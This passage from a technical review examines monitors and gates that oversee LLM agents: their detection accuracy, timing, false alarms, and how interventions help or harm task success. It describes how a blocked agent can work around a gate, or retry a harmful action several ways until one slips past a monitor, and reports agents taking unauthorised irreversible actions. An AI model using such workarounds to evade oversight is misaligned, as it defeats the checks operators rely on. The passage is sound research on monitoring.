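The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the two methods also respond differently to an alarm. One asks the agent to reflect, while the other restarts it and rules out an answer. A fairer test of timing would apply the same response at both points. Restarting is also an option here only because a failed research run does no harm beyond its cost. It wouldn't undo an email that an agent had already sent to the wrong customer.

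### Checkpoints that reveal the ending

An evaluation that scores a monitor "halfway through the run" relies on a point that nobody can identify until the run is over.

A checkpoint at 25% of a run gives the monitor five turns of a 20-turn run and 20 turns of an 80-turn run. If failed runs tend to be longer, the monitor can get a good AUROC just by counting the turns it has received. A live monitor can't do this, because at turn five it has five turns of every run.

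Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this leak with their rebuilt version of the automaton monitor from *Automata from Agent Traces*. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.630 when scored at 25% of each finished run. Its AUROC was 0.566 at a fixed turn, with a similar amount of the run available, and 0.571 at a fixed number of tokens. The run's final length alone gave 0.614. About half of the monitor's apparent advantage over chance at the 25% checkpoint therefore came from the run's final length, which isn't known until the run ends.

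*Last Step Matters* uses checkpoints of this kind, at every tenth of the finished run, and leaves out runs with fewer than 11 steps. Both choices require knowing the run's final length. This leak is unlikely to undermine the main finding, because leaks usually make a signal look better and the halfway scores on research tasks were still poor. But it could partly explain the higher midway figures on TerminalBench. It could also partly explain those of the second model that looked for repeated failed searches, since a longer run contains more searches.

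Hospitals have had a related problem with models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors often suspect sepsis and order blood tests and antibiotics before the patient meets the formal criteria. Those orders enter the patient's record, where a model can use them to predict sepsis. This raises the model's offline score, but its alarm then gives doctors information they already have.

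*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested a widely used commercial model on 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to test for or treat sepsis. The model was useful mainly for flagging patients whom doctors had already identified.

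### Before the decisive fact is visible

Sometimes no monitor could have raised the alarm earlier. Fayyazi and colleagues prove this for a set of tasks they built for the purpose. Each task has two versions that differ in a single fact. In one task, an agent has to cut a company's cloud bill and could do so by stopping a group of computers. The agent may stop them in the permitted version, but in the forbidden version a status page shows that another team has reserved them and that the agent may not stop them.

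Let $C_t$ be everything in the agent's context up to step $t$, and let $t_R$ be the step at which the decisive fact first appears. For every $t < t_R$ and every monitor $M$ that works from the context,

$$P\bigl(M(C_t) = 1 \mid \text{forbidden}\bigr) = P\bigl(M(C_t) = 1 \mid \text{permitted}\bigr),$$

where 1 stands for an alarm. The proof goes step by step. Both versions start with the same instructions, so the agent chooses its first action in the same way. The same action produces the same observation, because the differing fact hasn't come up yet. That makes the second action the same, and so on until $t_R$. Any score computed from the context then has the same distribution in both versions, and its AUROC for telling them apart is exactly 0.5. A probe on the agent's activations is no exception, because the activations depend only on the context and the model's weights. The measured values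 were between 0.48 and 0.51.

The bound still allows some prediction. A monitor may well detect that the agent is about to stop the computers without looking at the status page, but it will raise that alarm as often when stopping them is fine as when it isn't. The operator has to decide whether acting without checking is bad enough in itself to block.

The remedy that Fayyazi and colleagues propose is to let the gate look up the missing fact before a consequential action goes through. They call this "verify-before-act". In the example, the gate would read the status page itself. They combined this lookup with a monitor for violations that agents commit after seeing the fact:

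| Agent | What the monitor reads | AUROC once the fact is visible | Coverage of violations before the fact is visible | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | Gemma-4's own activations | 0.96 | 99% | 4.4% |
| gpt-oss | activations of another model reading the transcript | 0.86 | 95% | 3.7% |

A monitor on gpt-oss's own activations scored 0.78, barely more than a placebo control's 0.76. In a live test on gpt-oss, with 1,296 runs in each condition, the combined gate reduced the share of runs with a violation from 13.7% to 4.2%. It intervened four times for each violation it prevented. The agent's success rate also fell by 4.6 percentage points, more than the preset limit.

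The lookup works only if the gate's designers can say which facts matter and where to find them. They can plausibly do this for permissions, but it is much harder for a mistake whose consequences depend on something nobody has written down.

Even after the fact appears, the signal takes time to develop. Fayyazi and colleagues compared a probe on the agent's activations with a classifier trained on its text, at several moments before a violation. The AUROCs compare runs of the same model on the same type of task:

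| Moment | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the fact appears | 0.580 | 0.546 |
| Two actions before the violation | 0.660 | 0.714 |
| One action before | 0.756 | 0.778 |
| After the agent's reasoning, just before it writes the command | 0.985 | 0.916 |

The set of runs differs between rows, because about a fifth of the violating agents went straight from the fact to the violation. The last row is also an easier comparison, because its good cases are other kinds of actions. When the good cases were the same action with permission, the probe scored 0.916 and the text classifier 0.945.

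The strong signal appears in the short gap between the agent's decision and its command, where a blocking monitor can use it. An asynchronous monitor that takes even one turn to respond would have to raise its alarm from the much weaker evidence in the earlier rows.

### Measuring the delay

AUROC does not account for when a warning comes. When *SAFE* computes it for robot failures, each run's score is the highest value the signal reached at any point. A signal that peaks as the robot fumbles a cup gives the run the same score as one that peaks equally high a minute later.

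*SAFE* therefore also reports a detection time, which is the fraction of a failed run that has passed when the first alarm sounds. Runs without an alarm count as 1. The paper plots detection time against accuracy as the threshold changes, and marks when a human observer thought the failure happened or the robot needed help. Without such a mark, a detection time of 0.6 is hard to judge, because that is early if the robot drops the cup at 0.8 but too late if it drops it at 0.3.

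Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared five detectors in simulation and on a real robot arm that had to put a cup in a box. Two detectors, RND and PCA-KMeans, measure how unfamiliar the model's internal features are. Sampling and ACE measure how much the robot's possible actions vary. PFD, the paper's own method, makes small random changes to the model's weights and measures how much its actions change. Detection times are percentages of the run:

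| Detector | AUROC, real robot | Detection time, real robot | AUROC, simulation | Detection time, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 0.948 | 60.3 | 0.736 | 67.5 |
| PFD | 0.862 | 51.5 | 0.866 | 55.7 |
| PCA-KMeans | 0.822 | 50.7 | 0.625 | 71.9 |
| Sampling | 0.803 | 48.0 | 0.814 | 49.3 |
| ACE | 0.716 | 33.4 | 0.843 | 56.8 |

On the real robot, the ranking by AUROC is the reverse of the ranking by speed, possibly because a detector that raises alarms more readily is both earlier and less accurate. But the test had only 20 failures, and in simulation the two detectors with the lowest AUROC were also the slowest. So a developer can't infer detection time from AUROC and has to measure it.

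The score also depends on how detection time is defined. Lee and Har average it over detected failures only, so a detector that catches one failure in ten, at 10% of the run, would get an excellent score of 10 on their scale. *SAFE* counts each missed failure as 1, so the same detector would get 0.91, close to the worst possible score of 1.

Statisticians study this trade-off in the theory of quickest change detection, which grew out of factory quality control. A machine's measurements follow one distribution, $f_0$, until something breaks at an unknown time, and another, $f_1$, afterward. An inspector wants to notice the change quickly without stopping a working machine too often. The theory therefore uses the average delay between the change and the alarm, and the average time between false alarms, in place of the true and false positive rates.

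Page (1954), in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*, introduced the classic rule, which keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. For each new measurement $x_t$, the total becomes

$$W_t = \max\Bigl(0,\; W_{t-1} + \log\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\Bigr),$$

and the alarm sounds when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. While the machine is healthy, the log-ratio is negative on average, so the total keeps falling back to zero. After the change, it grows by an average of $D$ per step, where $D$ measures how different the two distributions are (their Kullback–Leibler divergence). Reaching the threshold then takes about $h/D$ steps. Setting $h = \log\gamma$ guarantees an average of at least $\gamma$ steps between false alarms, so

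$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{D}.$$

Lorden proved in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) that for large $\gamma$, essentially no rule can do better in the worst case.

Suppose a monitor's signal provides $D = 0.5$ per step after an agent has gone wrong. The delay is about 14 steps if the operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000 steps, and about 23 steps if the operator accepts one per 100,000. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer therefore adds only about nine steps, which is worthwhile for an agent that wastes tokens over hundreds of steps.

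This tradeoff works badly when harm follows quickly. If the agent does something irreversible four steps after going wrong, the threshold can be at most about 2, and the guarantee weakens to about one false alarm every seven steps. The approximation is rough at such low thresholds, and an agent's steps depend on one another far more than factory measurements do. If the first bad step is itself the deletion, a monitor that needs even one more step of evidence is too late whatever its threshold, and only a check on the proposed action can prevent the harm.

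## What happens to an agent after an alarm

An alarm that comes in time is useful only if the agent does better because of it. But an agent can repeat its mistake after a warning, and a gate can ruin a good run by undoing a correct step. The cost formulas for gates leave out both cases, because they are based on the assumptions that blocking a harmful action prevents all of its harm and that a false alarm only causes a fixed delay.

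### Recovery and disruption

Vasudev and colleagues measure both effects by running an agent on the same $N$ tasks with and without the gate, and counting four outcomes:

| | Fails with the gate | Succeeds with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without the gate | $A$ | $C$ (recoveries) |
| Succeeds without the gate | $B$ (disruptions) | $D$ |

The failure rate without the gate is $p = (A+C)/N$. The recovery rate $r = C/(A+C)$ is the share of failing runs that succeed with the gate, and the disruption rate $d = B/(B+D)$ is the share of successful runs that fail with it. The gate adds $C$ successes and removes $B$, so the success rate changes by $(C-B)/N$. Because $C = p\,r\,N$ and $B = (1-p)\,d\,N$,

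$$\text{change in success} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive exactly when

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

If the two rates are equal, the gate helps only an agent that fails more than half the time.

Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with the small open model Qwen-3-8B as the agent. The agent failed 89% of the time without the gate. The gate rescued 12% of the failing runs and derailed 56% of the successful ones. The threshold failure rate is therefore 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%, and the predicted change is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The gate derailed successful runs at nearly five times the rate it rescued failing ones, but the predicted change is still a gain because so few runs succeeded without the gate. With the same two rates, an agent that failed half the time would lose 22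 percentage points.

### Detection and effect

Recovery and disruption rates combine the monitor's accuracy with the effect of its alarms. Let $\rho$ be the chance that an alarm rescues a failing run, and $\delta$ the chance that an alarm derails a run that would have succeeded. If a run without an alarm ends as it would have ended without the gate, then

$$r = \text{TPR}\cdot\rho, \qquad d = \text{FPR}\cdot\delta,$$

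where TPR and FPR are counted over whole runs. The gate then raises the success rate when

$$\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} > \frac{(1-p)\,\delta}{p\,\rho}.$$

This has the same form as the earlier cost condition, with $\delta$ in place of the cost of a false alarm and $\rho$ in place of the cost of a miss. An ROC curve for whole runs gives the left side and recorded runs give $p$, but no offline score contains $\rho$ or $\delta$.

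Both numbers depend on what the gate does. A gate that only stops runs has $\rho = 0$ and $\delta = 1$, so it can save tokens but never raise the success rate. Even a perfect monitor, which flags every failing run and no others, raises the success rate by only $p\,\rho$. Vasudev and colleagues studied a case where rescue is unlikely, in which Qwen-3-8B wrote a software patch in one attempt and could not test it. The model failed 90% of the time, but a warning left its success rate at 10.0% and a retry lowered it to 7.8%, a drop small enough to be chance.

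The split assumes that an alarm's effect depends only on whether the run would have failed. Under that assumption, an agent that has deleted its only copy of the data would be as easy to rescue as one that has overlooked a single fact.

Luck also affects both rates. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task. Two attempts at the same task without a gate then have different outcomes half the time, so comparing them gives $r = d = 0.5$ although nothing intervened. The measured change in success is still correct on average because the lucky recoveries and unlucky disruptions cancel, but $r$ and $d$ on their own exaggerate what the alarms did.

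### An accurate critic that lowered success

In their main experiment, Vasudev and colleagues tested three agents, built on Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. They fine-tuned the critic, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, to predict failure from the agents' steps on HotpotQA and on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require web browsing and other tools. On tasks it had not trained on, the critic's AUROC was 0.982 for Qwen-3-8B, 0.966 for GLM-4.7 and 0.897 for MiniMax-M2.1, and 0.936 overall.

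The gate acted when the critic's probability of failure exceeded 0.6, up to three times per run. One version of the gate rolled back the agent's last action. The other let the action stand but warned the agent that it might lead to failure and asked it to reconsider. Each gate ran with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones. These are the average success rates, in percent, on 100 tasks from HotpotQA, 30 from GAIA and 202 from ALFWorld:

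| Benchmark | Agent | No gate | Rollback, raw | Rollback, calibrated | Warning, raw | Warning, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 31.1 |
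| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 |

On HotpotQA and GAIA, the gates lowered success in 23 of 24 comparisons and made no difference in the other. The only gains were on ALFWorld, where the agents failed at least 84% of the time. The largest was 2.8 points, for raw warnings to Qwen-3-8B. With this many tasks, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 4 points, so Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as evidence of direction, not size. (Their text also mentions a gain of 4.7 points from rollback on all 202 tasks, but their results show at most 2.1.)

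The offline score did not predict where the gate would help. The gate did harm on HotpotQA and GAIA, which were in the critic's training data, and helped a little on ALFWorld, a benchmark the critic had never trained on.

Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. For Qwen-3-8B on HotpotQA, calibrated rollback gave success rates between 43% and 54% at thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9, compared with 57% without a gate. Rolling back at random, as often as the critic would have, gave 49%. Using the critic at its usual threshold gave 51% in this test and 54.7% in the main experiment, so differences of a few points mean little here.

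Calibration mostly changed how often the gate intervened. It divides the critic's log-odds by a constant fitted to each agent, which pulls overconfident probabilities towards 50%. A fixed threshold of 0.6 on the calibrated probability is therefore equivalent to a threshold on the raw probability of 0.97 for GLM-4.7, 0.72 for Qwen-3-8B and 0.60 for MiniMax-M2.1. Interventions per task fell by 71%, 26% and 3% respectively. For GLM-4.7 on HotpotQA, the rollback gate did slightly worse after calibration, with far fewer interventions. On ALFWorld, calibration reduced Qwen-3-8B's gains, probably because the gate failed to intervene in some failing runs that could have been rescued.

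On HotpotQA, all the disruptions came from interrupting an agent that would have answered correctly at step 0 or 1. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term that can mean both "ghost man" and Westerners. Without the gate, the agent immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo", but with it the agent received three interventions and answered in Chinese characters, which counted as wrong. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend no interventions before step 2, and estimate that this recovers 2 to 3 points.

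Making the gate wait longer lowers success where agents need early help. When the gate could act only after step 5, Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotpotQA was 53%, close to the best result with any threshold. But on ALFWorld, the same restriction eliminated the gains. Success was 5.8% with warnings and 4.3% with rollback, compared with 5.8% without a gate.

### Bad alarms or bad responses?

Vasudev and colleagues attribute most of the harm to the interventions rather than to poor detection, but detection was also poor in use during one pass through HotpotQA. Without the gate, Qwen-3-8B failed 42 of the 100 tasks. The gate rescued 7 of those and derailed 11 of the other 58, so $r$ was 0.17, $d$ was 0.19, and the threshold was 53%. The agent's 42% failure rate was below that threshold, and it completed four fewer tasks with the gate than without it.

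In the same pass, the gate intervened at least three times in 78 tasks. Only 42 tasks in total were going to fail, so the gate must have intervened in at least 36 of the 58 runs that would have succeeded, a false positive rate of at least 62%. The critic's AUROC of 0.982 for this agent did not reflect this because it compared individual steps, drawn from only 21 tasks. A run of several steps gives the critic several chances to raise a false alarm.

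To separate the effect of rollback from the critic's ability to detect failures, Vasudev and colleagues estimated how much rollback would help on HotpotQA if a perfect critic acted only on failing runs. The gains were 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. Dividing these by the failure rates gives the chance $\rho$ that rollback rescues a failing run, which is about 18%, 16% and 11%. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would gain more, at 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points. A fresh attempt was therefore more likely to succeed than a failing run that the gate had interrupted.

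By this estimate, replacing the 0.6-billion-parameter critic with a larger one would add at most 4 to 8 points with this gate, because even a perfect critic would add no more than that. Vasudev and colleagues also trained critics with 14 billion parameters, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.927, slightly below the small critic's. However, they had only 158 training tasks and never used a large critic in a live gate.

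The more serious objection is that the gates were crude, since a generic warning gives the agent no idea what went wrong. When the agent's own model wrote a short explanation instead, Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without a gate. MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports better results with specific feedback on an agent's tool calls. Compared with generic feedback, this cut false blocks by more than two-thirds, to 2.9%, and raised task success to 22.1%. On unfamiliar kinds of tasks, success stayed at about 2% regardless of the feedback.

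The ALFWorld pilot is also a weak basis for estimating a disruption rate. Its numbers fit 16 successes in 150 runs, or about five successful tasks in each of three passes, with nine of the 16 derailed. Even if the 16 runs were independent, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 77%. On the full set of 202 tasks, the agent failed 94% of the time. The pilot correctly predicted a gain, but at that failure rate its numbers imply a gain of 8 points, almost three times the best one observed.

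A separate count of recoveries and disruptions on HotpotQA and GAIA conflicts with the main results. It lists 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM-4.7, which would mean that the gate helped, but none of the gates raised this agent's success rate on either benchmark. For these benchmarks, the success rates in the table above are therefore better evidence than the paper's recovery and disruption rates.

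### Stopping and restarting

Failure prediction has worked better for saving tokens. The coding-agent monitor by Wang and colleagues saved 20.4% of the tokens used by one agent, Qwen3.6-27B, while stopping about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. It also saved 14.6% to 16.0% for three other agents. Qwen3.6-27B normally solves 66.6% of the test tasks. Stopping 13.4% of its runs would lower that to 63.4%, because about a quarter of the stopped runs would have succeeded. Tokens per solved task would still fall by about 16%.

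They then used the alarms to restart the agent. In a cold restart, it starts again from nothing. In the other version, the new attempt doesn't include the old conversation, but the agent can inspect the code edits from the stopped run and apply or discard them. With a looser threshold, the monitor stopped 194 of 500 runs by Qwen3.6-27B, of which 114 were failing and 80 were good. Both kinds of restart used the same alarms, so only the effect of an alarm differed:

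| | Restart with old edits available | Cold restart |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| FPR | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Chance that an alarm rescues, $\rho$ | 28.9% (33 of 114) | 20.2% (23 of 114) |
| Chance that an alarm derails, $\delta$ | 8.8% (7 of 80) | 27.5% (22 of 80) |
| Recovery rate, $r$ | 19.7% | 13.8% |
| Disruption rate, $d$ | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| Failure rate above which the gate helps | 9.7% | 32.4% |
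| Change in success, percentage points | +5.2 | +0.2 |

The agent's failure rate was 33.4%, so the gains from cold restarts barely offset the losses. Keeping the old edits helped mainly after false alarms, when the agent could usually continue from its correct work instead of solving the task again. No offline score could have revealed this difference, because the monitor was the same in both cases.

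The better restart also used 43.8% more tokens in total than a single attempt, compared with 18.2% more for cold restarts, partly because the system let the stopped agent finish its edits first. Two other agents gained 3.0 to 4.0 points from restarts with their old edits. All the tests were on one coding benchmark.

### Correcting an agent in the middle of a run

Wang and colleagues also tested an existing method in which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, points out a coding agent's mistakes during the run. The success rate rose from 48.2% to 52.4% for the weakest of three agents and from 62.2% to 63.0% for the middle one, but fell from 66.6% to 63.4% for the strongest. This fits the recovery and disruption condition, since a stronger agent fails less often, which leaves fewer runs to rescue and more that an interruption could spoil. The strongest agent's disruption rate may also have been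 higher, but we can't tell from the success rates alone.

*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery and disruption much more thoroughly. The researchers took 1,864 runs by two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld (where agents write code to operate simulated apps). At every step before the last, they inserted one of four kinds of correction and let the agent finish. The corrections were the agent's own reflection, a critique from a checker, an action chosen by a stronger model, and advice based on past failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

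On AppWorld, every kind of correction did some harm when applied at a random step of a successful run, lowering the success rate by up to 14 points for Gemma and up to 32 for Qwen. Correcting every run once, at a step chosen in advance, helped Gemma but lowered Qwen's success rate by 9.9 points.

They then trained a monitor on the alternative endings to predict how much a correction at each step would help. They set its threshold with the aim of leaving at least 70% of successful runs alone. The monitor raised the score in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and mode of use, by an average of 7.8 points. In six combinations it corrected runs as they happened, and in the other six it went back to an earlier step of a finished run. They calculated most of these results from the recorded endings, but live runs on AppWorld with Gemma also showed gains.

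Part of this improvement came from luck. Li, Duan and colleagues also restarted runs from the same steps without adding a message, and this sometimes changed the outcome. For Qwen on ALFWorld, going back to an earlier step of a finished run gained 25.9 points, of which 17.3 remained after they subtracted the effect of rerunning. For Qwen on AppWorld, correcting runs as they happened gained 1.1 points, and none of that gain remained after the same subtraction.

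Correcting an agent too often can lower its score, even when the controller has improved on recorded decisions. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that decides whether an agent should ask the user, search, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. A new training method improved the controller's choices on recorded decisions, but in live use it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and lowered the score by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then added a rule that returned control to the agent for the rest of the run once the controller had proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. With this rule, the controller intervened at 23% of decision points, and the score rose by 0.034.

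Two runs of the unmodified agent differed by only 0.007, so luck is unlikely to explain the reversal. But the experiment couldn't show that the trained controller was better than a fixed schedule with a similar number of interventions. The higher scores also came with more unauthorised irreversible actions, so the controller made the agent more competent but not safer.

### Warnings and blocks for unsafe actions

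Safety gates have a similar trade-off, but between preventing violations and completing tasks. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, gave four agents a model that predicts the consequences of a proposed action. The agents either received the predictions as advice or had to revise any action predicted to be unsafe.

On digital office tasks, advice changed the agents' safety scores by between −3.4 and +2.6 points out of 100. Blocking raised the scores of all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but lowered task completion for three of them, by up to 8.4 points. On simulated household tasks, blocking lowered the share of runs that succeeded safely for three agents and raised it from 20% to 33% for the fourth. Blocking also used 6.3 times as many tokens on the office tasks and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks.

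When Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gains remained. An alarm alone may make an agent more careful, even if the reason given is wrong. Anyone who compared the gated agent with an ungated one would credit that improvement to the predictor. Random alarms, like those in the HotpotQA experiment, are a better control.

### Runs with the same risk and different prospects

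Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, tested the assumption that all failing runs are equally easy to rescue. They returned ALFWorld agents to the same point in a run and tried three options: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. When the predicted failure risk was above 0.7, handing over was best at 46% of points and quitting at 48%. The two groups were mixed along the risk scale, so no threshold could separate them, however well calibrated the scores were.

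Two versions of the same model were trained on the same 26 features, one to predict whether the run would fail and the other to predict how well the expert would do if it took over. On a scale where a success is worth 1 and a failure −1, decisions based on predicted failure were on average 0.513 worse than the best available option, compared with 0.094 for decisions based on the expert's predicted result.

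A live test on 300 new tasks used GPT-5.4 as the expert. A gate based on failure risk handed 48% of the tasks to the expert, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. A controller trained on the outcomes of the different options handed over 35%, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate. After penalties for handing over and for each step, the controller scored only 0.03 higher than quitting every task at the start. On two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was only a second check by the same model, training on outcomes made little difference even in offline tests.

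Predicting failure can still be useful when the response suits most failing runs. In the AppWorld tests by Li, Duan and colleagues, Gemma succeeded on 69.0% of tasks without corrections. When runs were corrected as they happened, a monitor trained on failure labels raised this to 72.5%, and the monitor trained on measured benefits raised it to 73.6%. The difference was larger when the monitor could go back to any step of a finished run, where the failure-trained monitor reached 69.3% and the benefit-trained monitor 73.4%.

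Choosing which step to correct is harder than finding the failing run. Across the 14 uncertainty signals that Li, Duan and colleagues tested on AppWorld, those that were better at detecting failing runs were no better at finding the steps where corrections helped. For Qwen, they tended to be worse. Correcting the agent where it first went wrong didn't work well either. A second model usually placed the first mistake in the last third of a recoverable run, while corrections helped most in the middle.

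Measuring the effect of alarms takes a lot of compute because the agent has to run again for each possible response. Zhang and colleagues found that trying both continuing and handing over from a given point took about twice as much compute as continuing alone. In a test with four options, they kept 92% of the benefit with a quarter of the extra runs, which they chose by how uncertain the controller was about the result.

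## How a gate alters the rest of the run

A gate that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the false positive rate is 1% per step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of 50 steps is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39.5%. After a false alarm, the agent is in a situation that the recorded runs don't contain, so nobody has measured the monitor's error rates there.

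### False alarms over many steps

Longer runs are more likely to have a false alarm. If a monitor falsely flags 1% of harmless steps, 63% of harmless 100-step runs have at least one false alarm, as do 87% of 200-step runs. An operator who wants to interrupt at most 5% of harmless 50-step runs needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per step. Claude Code's full pipeline flagged only 0.4% of harmless tool calls, but at that rate a session with 200 harmless calls has a 55% chance of at least one false block.

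These figures assume independent steps, but the steps of a run are usually related. For example, an agent that has to edit a file of passwords may set off the monitor with every edit. An operator therefore can't work out from the step-level rate alone how many runs the gate will interrupt. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, anywhere from 1% to 50% of 50-step runs can have a false alarm. The share is 1% if the monitor flags every step of one run in a hundred and nothing else, and 50% if no run has more than one false alarm. If all the false alarms fall on a tenth of the runs, at 10% per step, then about 10% of runs have at least one, and those runs average five each.

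Step-level and run-level AUROCs aren't comparable. A step-level AUROC compares single steps, so a run of 200 steps counts twenty times as much as a run of ten. A run-level AUROC counts each run once and often uses the highest step score in the run, which tends to be higher in long runs.

*AgentForesight* (2026) tested eight general-purpose language models as live auditors, and they raised false alarms on 43% to 98% of safe runs, depending on the model. A small model trained for the job raised them on 2.4%.

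Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, set the threshold for the whole run instead. If $M_t$ is the safety signal at step $t$, they look for a threshold $c$ such that

$$P\bigl(M_t > c \text{ at any step } t \mid \text{the run would succeed}\bigr) \le \alpha.$$

One way to set the threshold is to record the highest score in each successful run and put the threshold near the top of these maxima. This works even when the steps in a run depend strongly on one another, because each maximum comes from a real run. To be 95% sure that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, an operator needs at least 59 successful runs, or 299 for a rate of at most 1%.

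Even a gate that uses perfectly calibrated forecasts can stop most of the runs that would have succeeded. Suppose 30% of runs would succeed without a gate, and a calibrated forecast of success starts at 0.3 and moves in small steps until it reaches 0 or 1. The gate stops a run when the forecast falls to 0.2. Every forecast either falls to 0.2 or rises to 1, and the average has to stay at 0.3, so the gate stops 87.5% of runs. One in five of these would have succeeded, which is 17.5% of all runs and 58% of the runs that would have succeeded without the gate.

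Sadhuka and colleagues found a similar problem on HotpotQA with a language model that estimated the chance of success after each step. They aimed to stop at most 40% of successful runs, but stopping a run whenever the estimate fell below 0.4 stopped 60% of them. A threshold based on each run's maximum score stopped 12% of the successful runs but caught only 36% of the failing ones. Their full method estimates how much more likely the whole sequence of scores so far is in a failing run than in a successful one. It caught 78% of the failing runs and stopped 31% of the successful ones.

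### Situations the recordings lack

All these rates come from runs without a gate. When a gate blocks an action, the agent has to try something else. An agent that isn't allowed to delete a temporary folder might empty it file by file, or write a script to do the same. A monitor trained on ordinary runs may rate such a workaround as more suspicious than the original command, even if both are harmless. Rollbacks and warnings also lead to unfamiliar situations. Offline tests don't sample from a gate's induced distribution, which is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that arise once that particular gate is in use.

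For example, a monitor might have a false positive rate of 1% per step before its first alarm and 10% afterwards. A harmless 50-step run would then have 1.4 false alarms on average, compared with 0.5 if the rate stayed at 1%. The share of harmless runs with at least one false alarm would still be 39.5%. A test on recorded runs would measure a rate of 1%, which is correct for every step in the recordings.

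Blocking also gives an agent more chances to get a harmful action past the monitor. Claude Code's pipeline missed 17% of real oversteps. If an agent tries a harmful action in three different ways, and each has an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one gets through 43% of the time. The true figure is probably lower when the attempts are similar, because the monitor is likely to judge them alike. Agents and users may also adapt to a gate. For example, people who face constant approval requests stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

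### How small errors compound

Researchers have studied this kind of feedback most thoroughly in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a learner that disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations the expert encounters. If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the learner's total penalty over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$.

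The square arises because the first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps, with a probability of about $\epsilon$ each time, and can then spoil up to $T$ further steps, since the learner has no examples of the situations it is now in. A learner that has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers gets an average of 4.9 steps wrong in a run of 100, and 18.8 in a run of 200. If it recovered immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

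The extra loss grows only linearly with the run length $T$ if the learner's error rate is $\epsilon$ in the situations it encounters itself and its mistakes are easy to correct. Let $u$ be the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra loss is then at most $uT\epsilon$. $u$ stays small even in long runs if the expert can always recover within a few steps, but an irreversible mistake can make $u$ as large as $T$, and the bound is then quadratic again.

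Ross and colleagues developed an algorithm called DAgger to meet the first condition. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on these examples and all earlier ones. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes DAgger as a standard method for reducing compounding errors.

But learning from recordings alone doesn't always lead to quadratic growth. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the loss can grow linearly when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner can represent the expert's policy and uses one policy for all steps, and training uses the log score. Their analysis follows whole runs instead of averaging the error over steps. If the chance of any deviation during a run of $T$ steps is $\delta$, the extra loss is at most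 $T\delta$.

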